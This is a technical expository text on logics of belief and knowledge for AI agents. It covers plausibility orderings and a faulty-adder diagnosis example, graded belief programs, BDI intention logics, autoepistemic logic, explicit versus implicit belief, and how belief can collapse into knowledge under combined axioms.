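A model with finitely many worlds always has a set of most plausible worlds, and belief arrows can lead to them. An infinite model may have no such set. For example, an agent might consider every whole number possible and find any infinite set of numbers more plausible than any finite one. It would then believe that the actual number is greater than 10, greater than 1,000, and so on for every whole number. But no whole number is greater than all the others, so no world fits all of the agent's beliefs and no arrows can represent them. Any finite number of these beliefs can be true together, so the lottery problem arises here only for infinite conjunctions.

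Belief under an assumption α, written K(α → φ), is the special case in which α is true in the most plausible of the worlds the agent cannot rule out and false in the rest. With a ranking, the agent can still base its beliefs on the remaining worlds when evidence refutes α.

### A faulty adder

Friedman and Halpern illustrate the framework with an agent that tests a circuit for faults. The circuit is a *full adder*, which adds three bits and outputs a sum bit and a carry bit. It has five gates:

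- X1, an exclusive-or gate, outputs 1 if exactly one of inputs 1 and 2 is 1.
- X2 does the same with X1's output and input 3. Its output is the sum bit.
- A1, an and gate, outputs 1 if inputs 1 and 2 are both 1.
- A2 does the same with X1's output and input 3.
- O1, an or gate, outputs 1 if A1 or A2 does. Its output is the carry bit.

A world specifies which gates are faulty and the value on every line. Working gates follow these rules, while faulty ones may output anything. The agent sees only the values of the three inputs and the two outputs, so it knows whatever is true in every world that matches those values.

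If all three inputs and both outputs are 1, the circuit has given the right answer. The agent still does not know that all the gates work. A2 might be faulty, for example, since A1's output is enough to make the carry bit 1. But the world with no faults is the most plausible one, so the agent believes that the circuit works.

Now let the inputs be 1, 0 and 1. They add up to two, so a working adder would output a sum of 0 and a carry of 1. The agent sees a sum of 1 and a carry of 0.

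A fault in X1 alone can explain this. If X1 wrongly outputs 0, then X2 receives 0 and 1 and correctly outputs 1, while A1, A2 and O1 all output 0. If X1 works, it outputs 1. X2 should then output 0, so X2 must be faulty. A2 should output 1 and O1 should pass it on, so A2 or O1 must be faulty as well.

The agent therefore knows that either X1 is faulty, or X2 is faulty together with A2 or O1. Of the 32 possible combinations of faulty gates, 22 fit this description, and no single gate is faulty in all of them. The agent's beliefs depend on how it ranks the combinations.

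One option is to rank the combinations by number of faults. Only one combination with a single fault fits the observations, so the agent has one diagnosis, {X1}. Another option is to treat one combination as more plausible than another only if its faults are a proper subset of the other's. Then {X1} and {X2, O1} can't be compared, and the agent has three diagnoses: {X1}, {X2, O1} and {X2, A2}.

| Statement | Does the agent know it? | Believed, ranking by number | Believed, ranking by inclusion |
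|---|---|---|---|
| Some gate is faulty | yes | yes | yes |
| X1 or X2 is faulty | yes | yes | yes |
| X1 and X2 are not both faulty | no | yes | yes |
| A1 works | no | yes | yes |
| X1 is faulty | no | yes | no |
| X2 works | no | yes | no |

Which ranking is suitable depends on what the agent knows about failure rates. If every gate fails independently with the same small probability, a combination with more faults is much less likely than one with fewer. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, {X1} is 99 times as likely as {X2, O1}. If the rates differ and the agent does not know them, counting faults can mislead it. If X1 fails once in a million times and the other gates once in a hundred, {X2, O1} is about a hundred times as likely as {X1}. Adding a fault to a combination still makes it less likely, however small the individual rates are, and the ranking by inclusion relies only on this. Friedman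 and Halpern point out that both rankings match assumptions already made in research on automated diagnosis, where Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory used inclusion.

### Conditioning on a prior

The agent can run further tests. In an interpreted system, its local state then becomes the list of its tests and their results. Friedman and Halpern assume that it has a clock, never forgets and begins with a *prior*, which is a plausibility measure on the possible histories of the system. At each later time, it drops the histories that its local state rules out and leaves the order of the rest unchanged. If C is what it has learned, the rule is:

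**A is at least as plausible as B given C if and only if A ∩ C is at least as plausible as B ∩ C.**

This is the counterpart of conditioning in probability theory, which also keeps the relative likelihood of the remaining cases. Unlike conditioning, it still works when the agent learns something it firmly believed to be false. In Moore's problem with belief, an agent convinced that a solution is alkaline has no worlds left when the litmus paper turns red. An agent with a ranking still has the acid worlds, ranked as less plausible, and they become the most plausible once the alkaline worlds are gone.

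Suppose the agent with the adder now sets all three inputs to 0 and sees a sum of 0 and a carry of 1. A1 and A2 should both output 0 whatever X1 does, so A1, A2 or O1 must be faulty. This adds very little to the agent's knowledge, since it rules out only two of the 22 remaining combinations, {X1} and {X1, X2}. But {X1} was the only diagnosis of the agent that counts faults, and five new ones now replace it, each with two faults: {X1, A1}, {X1, A2}, {X1, O1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}.

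The agent that ranks by inclusion arrives at the same five diagnoses, but it does so by keeping {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}, which are compatible with the new result, and replacing {X1} with the smallest compatible combinations that contain it. Friedman and Halpern show that the two kinds of agent differ in this way in general. An agent that counts faults keeps the diagnoses that are compatible with a test result and adds none. If no diagnosis is compatible, it moves to combinations with more faults. An agent that ranks by inclusion may have to consider new combinations after every test.

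An agent can also lose a true belief this way. If the faulty gates are X1 and A1, the agent that counts faults was right after the first test to believe that X1 was faulty. The second test gave it only true information, but it now has two diagnoses in which X1 works, so it no longer believes that X1 is faulty.

*A qualitative theory of dynamic interactive belief revision* (Baltag and Smets, 2008) adds an attitude called *safe belief* to models with S5 knowledge and a plausibility ordering on worlds. An agent safely believes φ at the actual world if φ is true at every world that the agent cannot rule out and that is at least as plausible as the actual one. New true information cannot overturn such a belief. If X1 is the only faulty gate, then after the first test the agent safely believes that X1 is faulty, because every other combination that fits the result has more faults and is therefore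 less plausible.

Safe beliefs are always true, but an agent cannot tell by introspection whether its beliefs are safe, since this depends on which world is actual. Safe belief therefore satisfies the truth axiom but not negative introspection, like Hintikka's conception of knowledge. Baltag and Smets relate it to the philosopher Keith Lehrer's idea of knowledge that no truth can defeat. A plausibility ordering can thus represent this weaker kind of knowledge as well as S5 knowledge and belief.

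Their models also cover information that may be wrong, by ranking events as well as worlds. Suppose that after the first test a colleague reports that X1 works. The agent considers it more plausible that the colleague is right than mistaken, but it cannot rule out a mistake. Baltag and Smets's rule ranks worlds first by the plausibility of the new event and then, where events are equally plausible, by the old ranking. Every world in which the colleague is right therefore moves above every world in which he is not. An agent that counts faults would now believe that X2 and either A2 or O1 are faulty, but it still would not know that X1 works.

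### Where the ranking comes from

In an interpreted system, the agents' local states determine the arrows for knowledge, but nothing similar determines plausibility. Two agents that have run the same tests on the adder know the same things, but they disagree about X1 if one ranks by the number of faults and the other by inclusion. Friedman and Halpern acknowledge the problem but reply that priors reduce it to the question of where the first ranking comes from, which Bayesians also have to answer.

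Sometimes there is a natural way to rank worlds by plausibility. For the circuit, the ranking comes from what the agent knows about failure rates. For the sender that reasons about departing from its own program, Halpern and Moses rank histories in which everyone follows the program as more plausible than those in which someone does not. A visitor listening to strangers has less information on which to base a ranking. The example of Alice and the tribes shows that an agent can remain undecided between several rankings, but someone still has to specify those rankings.

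A ranking can also be very large. A plausibility measure compares sets of worlds, and the 32 combinations of faulty gates form more than four billion sets. Ordering the combinations themselves takes only a table of 32 × 32 comparisons, and the rule "fewer faults are more plausible" can replace the whole table. Time makes the task harder because the prior has to rank entire histories, and even a system with two global states can have infinitely many. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* raises the question of how an agent could describe such a prior, and suggests the shortcuts that make probabilities manageable, such as assuming that some events are independent or that what happens next depends only on the present state.

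Conditioning doesn't do much to narrow the choice of prior either. Friedman and Halpern consider agents that have a clock, never forget and never again take seriously a set of histories they once considered completely implausible. They prove that, however else such an agent changes its beliefs from one moment to the next, conditioning a suitable prior in a larger system can produce the same sequence of beliefs. The theory therefore makes definite predictions only once the designer has chosen a prior. The S5 analysis also depends on the designer's choice of runs, but it doesn't require the designer to rank them.

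### Programs that test how strong a belief is

A designer who has a ranking can use it in a program. Laverny and Lang (2005), in *From Knowledge-Based Programs to Graded Belief-Based Programs, Part I*, give the example of a traveller looking for a railway station:

**While you have no firm belief about whether the station is to the right or the left, ask someone. Then go the way you believe it is.**

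A traveller programmed to ask for directions until it *knew* the way might never stop asking, since even confident pedestrians are sometimes wrong. Laverny and Lang instead use ranking functions to give beliefs a strength. An agent believes φ with strength n if every world in which φ is false has a degree of surprise of at least n. Belief with infinite strength is knowledge. For statements about the world, each strength of belief behaves as in KD45. Laverny and Lang prefer rankings to probabilities for this reason, since with probabilities an agent could believe two statements to a given degree without believing their conjunction to that degree.

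A pedestrian's answer is also a ranking. A confident "It's on the right" gives "left" a degree of surprise of 2, and a hesitant one gives it 1. To combine an answer with its earlier beliefs, the agent adds the two degrees for each world, then subtracts the smallest total from every total so that at least one world again has degree 0.

| Answer | Surprise if right | Surprise if left | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
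| None yet | 0 | 0 | none |
| Hesitant "right" | 0 | 1 | right, strength 1 |
| Confident "left" | 1 | 0 | left, strength 1 |
| Confident "left" | 3 | 0 | left, strength 3 |

If "firm" means a strength of at least 2, the traveller stops asking after the third answer. Unlike under Baltag and Smets's rule, new information does not automatically override an existing belief. A hesitant "right" at this point would only reduce the strength of the belief in "left" to 2.

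Adding the degrees assumes that the answers are independent. If the traveller asked the same man three times, the belief would keep getting stronger even though the repeated answers gave no new information. Laverny and Lang solve this by adding hidden variables for what the man thinks, so that the traveller learns his opinion once and asking again has no effect.

Rankings also handle ordinary measurement error better than a single assumption does, because readings don't have to be either good or worthless. For example, a designer can specify that a thermometer is normally within 1 degree of the truth, that a larger error has surprise 1, that an error of more than 2 degrees has surprise 2, and that an error of more than 5 degrees is impossible.

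But belief strengths do not combine as probabilities do. In another of Laverny and Lang's examples, an agent takes three eggs from a box, smells each one and breaks it into a bowl if it seems good. A rotten egg is exceptional to degree 1, and so is a wrong result from the smell test. A bad egg in the bowl requires both, so the agent believes with strength 2 that each egg in the bowl is good. It also believes with strength 2 that *all* of them are good, because one bad egg is enough to make this false.

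With 1,000 eggs the strength would still be 2. If each egg in the bowl had a one in a thousand chance of being rotten, independently of the others, the probability that all of them were good would be only about 0.37. A ranking guarantees that beliefs combine, but, as in the lottery, the agent may firmly believe something that is probably false. Rankings approximate probability well only if exceptional events remain rare when taken together.

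An agent executing such a program has to work out what it believes each time it reaches a test, and no known method does this quickly in every case. The agent could instead follow a table of responses worked out in advance. This makes each step fast, but Laverny and Lang note that the table can be exponentially longer than the program. The companion paper, *From knowledge-based programs to graded belief-based programs, part II*, finds that predicting how a program will turn out requires a second layer of uncertainty, about which beliefs the agent will have after future observations.

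### Checking belief programs in advance

Other researchers give up KD45 and let programs test the agent's probabilities directly. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* uses a robot looking for coffee to show why a designer would want to check such a program before using it. The coffee is at position 2 and the robot is at 0, but the robot thinks it is equally likely to be at 0 or 1. When it tries to move one step east, it has an even chance of staying where it is. The robot believes its sensor is perfect, but the sensor detects coffee with probability 0.8 at position 2 and gives a false alarm with probability 0.1 one step away.

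After one attempt to move, the robot assigns positions 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of one quarter, one half and one quarter. If the sensor then signals coffee, the robot becomes certain that it is at 2. But it may have moved only one step from 0, in which case it is certain of something false. The probability that it moves one step and the sensor then signals coffee is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The model can represent this mistake because it describes the real sensor separately from the sensor the robot believes it has.

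If the robot took another reading and the sensor signalled no coffee, conditioning would fail, because the robot gives that result probability zero. Ranking functions avoid this problem. A designer who keeps probabilities can instead make sure the robot never considers its sensor perfect.

*On the Verification of Belief Programs* proves that no algorithm can decide, for every belief program and every property of this kind, whether the program has the property. The proof shows that belief programs can simulate machines that change state at random as they read a string of letters. It was already known that no algorithm can always decide whether some string gives such a machine at least a specified chance of ending in an accepting state. The result holds even if the effects of the robot's actions do not depend on its situation. Verification was already known to be undecidable for similar programs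 with sensing but no probabilities, so the problem is not specific to belief.

Some restricted cases are decidable, and *A Framework for Belief-based Programs and Their Verification* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2025) continues the study of which ones. *Verifying Belief-Based Programs via Symbolic Dynamic Programming* (Liu, Huang and colleagues) presents a general verification algorithm. It adapts a technique for planning under uncertainty that handles many possible situations together instead of one at a time. Because the general problem is undecidable, no such algorithm can settle every case.

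## Belief as a state the agent itself stores and uses

In all the accounts so far, a designer outside the agent works out what it knows or believes. Many researchers in artificial intelligence start instead from the information an agent stores in memory and acts on, whether or not it is true. *Exploring the Future with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2008) describes *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) theory as the predominant approach among logic-based theories of rational agents. BDI describes an agent by what it believes, what it wants and what it has committed to doing. The preference for knowledge is therefore strongest among people who analyse distributed systems, and does not extend to all research on multi-agent systems.

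### Commitments that depend on belief

BDI theory comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that people cannot work out the best course of action afresh at every moment, so they form intentions and stick to them. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, give the example of someone who decides in autumn to visit Paris the next spring, and over the following months picks a weekend, chooses the train over the plane and books a hotel. They give up the intention once they have made the trip or come to believe it is impossible.

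Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), turned this into a logic in which belief obeys KD45. In a slightly simplified form, they define intention in three steps:

- An agent has φ as an *achievement goal* if it wants φ to be true eventually and believes that φ is false now.
- The goal is *persistent* if the agent will keep it until it believes that φ is true or that φ will never be true.
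- The agent *intends* φ if φ is a persistent goal and the agent believes that it will bring φ about by some action of its own.

Knowledge can't explain why an agent drops a goal that it wrongly believes it has achieved. Suppose a courier robot leaves a parcel at the wrong house, believes it has delivered the parcel, and drives back to the depot. It doesn't know that it has delivered the parcel, because it hasn't. If agents kept their goals until they knew they had achieved them, the robot would still be trying to deliver it.

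Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin went further and made belief part of the goal itself. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent can have the goal that a message arrives even if it believes it will never find out whether the message has arrived. Herzig and Longin rule this goal out by requiring the agent to want to eventually *believe* that the message has arrived. This suits an agent that has to keep track of which tasks it has finished, but people sometimes want things they will never be able to check, such as the happiness of their descendants.

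Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, also use KD45 for belief, but treat intention as an attitude in its own right. They compare agents that give up intentions under different conditions. A *blindly committed* agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it. A *single-minded* agent also drops the intention if it stops believing that success is possible. Rao and Georgeff assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. For a blindly committed agent that intends φ, they can then argue as follows:

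1. The agent either intends φ until it believes φ, or intends φ forever.
2. It does not intend φ forever, so it will eventually believe φ.

It doesn't follow that φ will be true. The robot on the track may intend to reach its goal region, get a reading of 3 from a glitching sensor at position 0, and stop there, believing that it has arrived. To prove that an agent achieves what it intends, Rao and Georgeff add the truth axiom, which holds for agents they call *competent*. They admit that real agents often can't meet this standard, since it requires true beliefs about the future, and suggest requiring only true beliefs about the present or about simple actions. The truth axiom is then an extra condition that some agents satisfy, rather than part of what belief means.

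Rao and Georgeff also point out a weakness in the proof, which is that it never uses their axiom that agents act on their intentions. An agent that does nothing and eventually persuades itself that it has succeeded meets all the conditions. They therefore also prove that a single-minded agent comes to believe it has succeeded if it performs only intended actions and keeps its beliefs about the outcome while doing so. If the agent is also competent, it does succeed.

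### Beliefs as entries in a database

Programmers rarely implement these logics directly. Rao explained in 1996 that proving theorems and checking models in them is too complex, so working BDI systems store beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures. Rao's language AgentSpeak(L) describes agents of this kind. A program has a *belief base*, a list of facts, and a set of plans. Each plan specifies what to do after a certain event if certain queries to the base succeed. For example, the courier robot might have the plan "when a parcel arrives, if you believe that the bridge is closed, take the long road". If its camera reports a closed bridge, the robot adds "the bridge is closed" to its base.

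If we say the agent believes φ when a query for φ succeeds, we can check such a base against the axioms. The table describes AgentSpeak(L) and Jason, a popular language based on it.

| Axiom | Does the belief base satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| K (closure under consequence) | Only as far as the agent's rules go. With the rule "the parcel will be late if the bridge is closed", the agent can infer a late parcel from a closed bridge. If it believes that the parcel will not be late, it does not infer that the bridge is open. |
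| D (consistency) | Yes, if the base can hold only positive facts. In Jason it can also hold negated ones, so if one colleague reports that the bridge is closed and another that it is not, the agent may store both. |
| 4 and 5 (introspection) | Only in a practical sense. The base usually has no entries about the agent's own beliefs, but a plan can test whether a query succeeds or fails, so the agent can act on its lack of a belief. |
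| T (truth) | No. Nothing compares the entries with the facts. |

A belief base is therefore much weaker than KD45, and its properties depend on the language and the program. In *Proving BDI properties of agent-oriented programming languages*, Bordini and Moreira (2004) formally define belief, desire and intention in terms of the steps an AgentSpeak(L) program takes when it runs, then work out which of nine principles from Rao and Georgeff's theory hold. The principles derive from Bratman's view that it is irrational to intend something one believes one will not do, but not irrational to intend something without believing one will succeed.

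Other researchers have brought logic back into agent programs. Winkelhagen, Dastani and Broersen, in *Beliefs in Agent Implementation*, allow explicit belief operators in the belief base and use separate languages for what an agent stores and what it can query. A list of facts also represents uncertainty poorly, since it cannot record that the parcel is in one of two vans without specifying which. Vezina and Esfandiari (2022), in *Epistemic Reasoning in Jason*, add possible worlds to Jason for such cases and examine how much this reduces performance.

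### An agent that reflects on its own beliefs

A plan that tests whether a query fails relies on the agent's lack of a belief. Moore, whose theory of planning used knowledge, later developed *autoepistemic logic*, a logic of belief for reasoning from the absence of a belief. His example is his own belief that he has no older brother. Nobody told him so, but he would know if he had one, and he knows of none.

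Moore distinguishes this from *default reasoning*, such as "most MIT graduates are eldest sons, so I am probably one". A default conclusion can be false even if all its premises are true, whereas the conclusion about the brother must be true if Moore is right that he would have heard of one.

The logic adds an operator L to ordinary propositional logic, with LP read as "I believe P". Given some premises, which set of beliefs T should an ideal reasoner adopt? Moore takes three conditions from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker:

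1. T contains everything that follows from its members by propositional logic.
2. For every statement P that T contains, it also contains LP.
3. For every statement P that T leaves out, it contains ¬LP.

A set that meets these conditions is *stable*. But a stable set may contain beliefs that have nothing to do with the premises, so Moore adds a condition that excludes them:

**T is grounded in the premises if every belief in T follows, by propositional logic, from the premises together with correct reports of what is and is not in T.**

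Let b stand for "I have an older brother", and let the only premise be b → Lb. If b is not in T, then ¬Lb is, and ¬b follows. If b is in T, then T is not grounded, because b does not follow from b → Lb and Lb. The agent must therefore believe that it has no older brother. If it later learns that it has one and adds b to its premises, it no longer draws this conclusion. Logicians call such reasoning *nonmonotonic*, because adding premises can remove conclusions.

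Like knowledge-based programs, premises can have several solutions or none, because they involve the same circularity. What the agent should believe depends on what it does believe. With the premises "if I don't believe P, then Q" and "if I don't believe Q, then P", the agent can believe either P or Q, but has no grounds for believing both. The premise "if I don't believe P, then P" has no solution. If the agent doesn't believe P, the premise implies P, so the agent has to believe it, but once it does, nothing supports that belief.

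Now suppose we add the truth axiom as a premise, and let P be "I will win the lottery".

1. Suppose that P is in T. Then LP is a correct report of what is in T.
2. LP and the premise LP → P together imply P.
3. So P has the support that groundedness requires, and the agent may believe that it will win.

The agent believes P only because it believes P, and it could justify any other statement in the same way. Moore concludes that an agent that assumes it is infallible is liable to believe anything.

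The agent will still *believe* LP → P for every P. If P is in T, then LP → P follows from P. If P is not in T, then ¬LP is, and LP → P follows from ¬LP. This matches the KD45 theorem that an agent believes each of its beliefs to be true. The agent may hold LP → P as a conclusion but must not use it as a reason for believing anything.

Drew McDermott had already run into this problem when he tried to base a nonmonotonic logic on S5. His logic collapsed into ordinary S5, in which new premises never remove conclusions. Moore explains that with the truth axiom among the premises, any statement belongs to some acceptable set of beliefs, so "I don't believe P" never holds in all of them. Reasoning from a lack of belief needs such statements. Moore therefore drops the truth axiom and keeps the rest of S5. The remaining axioms can also be left out of the premises, since they do not change which sets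 are stable and grounded.

Moore considers reading L as "I know" instead, which would make the truth axiom correct, and suggests that S5 would then be the right logic. But he also remarks that an agent can tell only what it does not believe. It cannot in general tell what it does not know, because one of its beliefs may be false without its realizing this. This remark counts against S5's axiom of negative introspection.

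Moore later showed that a stable set of beliefs corresponds to a set of possible worlds, where the agent believes whatever is true in all of them. If the set of worlds is not empty, this is again the KD45 model of belief. Perfect reflection therefore leads to KD45, but it also makes the agent logically omniscient. Moore presents the theory as an ideal that real agents should approach as they get more time and memory.

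### Explicit and implicit belief

No database contains all the consequences of its entries. In 1984, Hector Levesque distinguished *explicit* beliefs, which an agent actively holds, from *implicit* beliefs, which follow from the explicit ones. The usual possible-worlds definition describes implicit belief. For explicit belief, Levesque replaced possible worlds with *situations*, in which a statement can be true, false, neither or both.

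This removes omniscience but also blocks some very easy inferences. Suppose an agent explicitly believes that Fido is a terrier and that if Fido is a terrier, he is a dog. In a situation where "Fido is a terrier" is both true and false, both beliefs are true, the second because its condition is also false. "Fido is a dog" need not be true there, so the agent need not believe it. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) object in *A computational model of belief* that anyone with these two beliefs clearly believes that Fido is a dog, and that many logics of explicit belief fail to predict this.

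Kurt Konolige, a colleague of Moore's, modelled the reasoning process itself. In his *deduction model*, an agent has an initial list of sentences and a set of rules for deriving more. The rules need not yield every consequence of those sentences, so a designer can include the rule that takes the agent from "Fido is a terrier" to "Fido is a dog" and leave out the ones needed for difficult theorems.

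Kaplan and Schubert allow any mechanism that always answers in finite time, which they call a *belief machine* and describe with two functions. TELL gives the machine a sentence and may change its state, and ASK returns "yes" or "no" to a query. An agent believes φ if ASK returns "yes" for φ. Most people believe that twelve is not a prime number, even if they have never thought about it, because they can see this at once. They have to work out whether 97 is prime, so they have no belief about it until they do. The machine's answers may be false, unlike those in sound algorithmic knowledge.

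The model also shows when one agent can use its own mind to predict another's. Suppose that Ann and Bob have identical belief machines and that Ann knows some of Bob's beliefs. She can take a fresh copy of the machine, TELL it those beliefs and ASK it about ψ. If it returns "yes", she concludes that Bob believes ψ. Kaplan and Schubert prove that this is reliable if the machine satisfies three conditions:

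- Telling it something it already believes does not change its beliefs.
- Any set of beliefs it can reach can also be reached by telling it finitely many sentences, each of which it accepts without giving up an earlier belief.
- If it accepts a list of sentences in this way, it also does so in any other order, and ends up with the same beliefs.

A machine that uses defaults can break the third condition. Suppose it assumes that birds fly unless told otherwise, and knows that penguins are birds that do not fly. If it is told first that Tweety is a penguin and then that Tweety is a bird, it has nothing to retract. If it is told these facts in the opposite order, it first concludes that Tweety flies and then has to retract that conclusion. If Ann knows only that Bob believes Tweety is a bird, she will conclude from her simulation that he thinks Tweety flies, even if he also knows that Tweety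 is a penguin.

### Computing possible worlds from a belief base

Since 2018, Emiliano Lorini has developed a logic that keeps both a database and possible worlds but derives the worlds from the database. In the simplest case, with one agent and formulas about the facts, the definitions are:

**The agent explicitly believes φ if φ is in its belief base. It implicitly believes φ if φ is true in every world where all the formulas in its base are true.**

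Let p be "the bridge is closed", q "the parcel will be late" and r "the customer is at home". The courier robot's base contains two formulas, p and p → q. The three propositions give eight worlds. Both formulas are true in only two of these, where p and q are true and r is either true or false.

| Formula | Explicit belief? | Implicit belief? |
|---|---|---|
| p | yes | yes |
| p → q | yes | yes |
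| q | no | yes |
| ¬q → ¬p | no | yes |
| r ∨ ¬r | no | yes |
| r | no | no |

If the bridge is actually open, the real world is not one of the two worlds compatible with the robot's beliefs, and the truth axiom fails. The robot's explicit belief that the bridge is closed is then false, and its implicit belief that the parcel will be late may also be false. If someone adds ¬q to the base, no world makes all three formulas true. The robot then implicitly believes every formula, although it explicitly believes only those three and can still act on them.

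To represent beliefs about beliefs, a world must also specify each agent's base. Suppose an agent considers possible only worlds in which it has the same base as it actually does and every formula in that base is true. Its implicit beliefs then satisfy both introspection axioms. If there is at least one such world, they also satisfy the consistency axiom, which gives KD45.

This version of the theory is closely related to those built on knowledge. If we treat the belief base as the agent's local state, we ascribe to the agent knowledge of whatever is true in all the worlds where it has the same base. The agent implicitly believes whatever is true in all of those worlds where the base is also true. Implicit belief is therefore belief under an assumption, as Moses and Shoham define it, and the assumption is that everything in the agent's belief base is true. The assumption thus comes from the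 agent's memory, whereas in Moses and Shoham's theory the designer chooses it.

By 2025, logicians had extended the construction to motivation by also using belief bases to determine which states an agent finds attractive or repulsive. In 2026, others were working on agents that hold contradictory beliefs because they have never done the reasoning that would reveal the contradiction. New evidence may lead such an agent to drop one of those beliefs and become consistent without ever noticing the conflict.

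### What connects an entry to the world

People who prefer to start from knowledge reply that we can't learn anything about the world from a stored sentence until someone specifies how the two are connected. If a programmer replaces "the bridge is closed" with "x17" everywhere in the courier robot's program, the robot behaves as before. The entry is about the bridge because the camera adds it when the bridge is closed.

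To describe this connection, the designer has to compare the entry with the state of the bridge in each way things could go, as an interpreted system does. If the bridge is closed at every point where the entry is present, a robot with the entry knows that the bridge is closed. If this holds only at points where the camera is working, the robot believes that the bridge is closed, on the assumption that the camera is working. Belief bases and belief machines specify how an agent handles its sentences but not how those sentences relate to the facts, so they cannot determine which case applies.

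The reply shows that designers need to specify this connection, but the entries are still needed. Suppose the bridge is open and two courier robots set out. One has a false entry that the bridge is closed and takes the long road, while the other has no such entry and drives straight across. Neither knows that the bridge is closed, so knowledge of a closure cannot explain why they take different routes. An S5 analysis can add that the first robot knows its camera reported a closed bridge, but this explains the detour only if the robot also treats the report as true.

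## What belief changes in the logic: combined operators, groups and computing costs

An engineer describing the robot on the long road would want to say that it believes the bridge is closed but does not know it. This requires a logic with two operators, B for belief and K for knowledge. The obvious way to build one is to use KD45 for B, S5 for K, and axioms that connect them, but two very natural connecting axioms together rule out false beliefs. If belief caused such problems everywhere, or made reasoning slower, that would be a good reason to work with knowledge alone.

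### How belief collapses into knowledge

The two connecting axioms are:

- **Entailment:** Kφ → Bφ. Whatever an agent knows, it also believes.
- **Conviction:** Bφ → BKφ. An agent that believes φ believes that it knows φ.

Fred is sure that his son Harry does not take drugs and would claim to know it, so he fits the conviction axiom. Halpern (1996), in *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?*, traces the problem to the philosopher Wolfgang Lenzen and gives a short proof. Let p be "Harry does not take drugs", and suppose that Fred believes p although it is false.

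1. By conviction, Fred believes that he knows p.
2. Since p is false, the truth axiom implies that he does not know p.
3. By negative introspection, he knows that he does not know p.
4. By entailment, he believes that he does not know p.
5. Fred now believes both that he knows p and that he does not, which the consistency axiom forbids.

The falsity of p matters only in step 2. If p is true but Fred does not know it, perhaps because he is right by luck, the other steps still hold. So every belief is knowledge, and since knowledge entails belief, the two operators mean the same thing.

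Step 3 sounds wrong. Fred does not know that Harry is drug-free, but he thinks he does, so he hardly knows that he does not know. In the everyday sense of "know", anyone who mistakes a false belief for knowledge is a counterexample to negative introspection. For ascribed knowledge the step is harmless, because it means only that Fred's state determines that his information leaves p open. Which assumption to give up therefore depends on what K stands for.

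One solution is to drop conviction. Moses and Shoham do this, as in the example of the robot with the glitching sensor, and so do Friedman and Halpern. Halpern is most sympathetic to this approach because it makes situations relatively easy to model. But it cannot describe Fred, because with S5 and entailment still in place, an agent that believes something without knowing it always believes that it does not know it.

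### Giving up negative introspection

Stalnaker, whose conditions Moore used for autoepistemic logic, keeps both connecting axioms and gives up negative introspection for knowledge. Gamboa Guzman and Rozier (2024), in *Stalnaker's Epistemic Logic in Isabelle/HOL*, set out the system. Knowledge satisfies K, T and 4, which together make up the logic S4. Belief has to satisfy entailment, conviction, consistency and two further axioms:

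- Bφ → KBφ. An agent knows what it believes.
- ¬Bφ → K¬Bφ. An agent knows what it does not believe.

Fred can therefore tell what he believes, but he cannot always tell whether he knows it. From these axioms Stalnaker derives a definition of belief:

**An agent believes φ if and only if it does not know that it does not know φ. In symbols, Bφ ↔ ¬K¬Kφ.**

*Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* gives a proof along these lines:

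1. Suppose the agent believes φ. By conviction it believes that it knows φ, so by consistency it does not believe that it does not know φ. By entailment, it does not know that either.
2. Suppose the agent does not believe φ. Then it knows that it does not believe φ. Since knowing φ would imply believing it, the agent can conclude that it does not know φ, so it knows that it does not.

Under S5, "does not know that it does not know φ" amounts to "knows φ", so the definition would bring the collapse back.

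Rewriting the consistency axiom with this definition produces a law about knowledge alone, ¬K¬Kφ → K¬K¬φ. Adding this law to S4 gives the logic S4.2, which is weaker than S5. In S4.2, the arrows are reflexive, transitive and *confluent*, meaning that if w points to both x and y, some world z can be reached from both.

The smallest model of a false belief in this system is the earlier two-world model in which axiom 5 fails. In that model, p is false at w and true at v, and arrows run from w to itself, from w to v, and from v to itself. At w the agent does not know that it does not know p, so by the definition it believes p, even though p is false there.

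We can add a world u where p is true, with arrows to itself, w and v. At u the agent's belief in p is true, but the agent does not know p because it considers w possible. At v the agent has the same beliefs and knows p. Knowledge in Stalnaker's system therefore requires more than true belief.

The laws for belief alone are exactly those of KD45. *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2016) describes this kind of belief as subjective certainty.

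The definition works only if knowledge satisfies positive introspection (axiom 4), which some philosophers also reject. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* finds that without axiom 4, Stalnaker's axioms still give KD45 for belief, but the definition combined with the law ¬K¬Kφ → K¬K¬φ does not. Suppose an agent at world 1 considers worlds 2 and 3 possible but not world 4. At 2 or 3, it would consider world 4 possible. Let p be true only at 2 and 4, and q only at 3 and 4. The agent would know p at 2 and q at 3, so at 1 it believes each. But it would know "p and q" only at 4, so at 1 it does not believe the conjunction.

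Stalnaker's solution is harder to use for people who analyse distributed systems. Arrows based on identical local states always run both ways, but the arrow from w to v has no arrow back, so a designer who wants S4.2 knowledge cannot compute it by comparing local states in the standard way.

### Restricting entailment

Halpern shows that one can keep S5, KD45 and conviction by restricting entailment to statements about the world, which contain neither K nor B. An agent that knows the bridge is closed must then believe it, but need not believe everything it knows about its own knowledge.

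In the models for this logic, W is the set of worlds compatible with the agent's information, and W′ is a non-empty subset of W to which the agent assigns probability 1. The agent knows whatever is true throughout W and believes whatever is true throughout W′. When we evaluate what it believes about its own knowledge, we replace W with W′, because the agent assigns the other worlds probability 0.

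Let W contain w, where p is false, and v, where p is true, and let W′ contain only v. At w the agent wrongly believes p, and it believes that it knows p. It also knows that it does not know p, because w is in W. Step 4 of the collapse proof no longer follows, so there is no contradiction.

It is odd for an agent to know something it does not believe. Halpern replies that the philosophical arguments that knowledge entails belief concern ordinary facts, and that it is unclear what would count as a justification for believing that one does not know p. The result is also less odd if the designer ascribes K from outside. The designer can see that the agent's information does not determine whether p is true, even though the agent is certain that p is true.

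An engineer can combine knowledge and belief operators in one logic by dropping or weakening one assumption. For S5 knowledge in interpreted systems, that means giving up conviction or restricting entailment.

### Common belief

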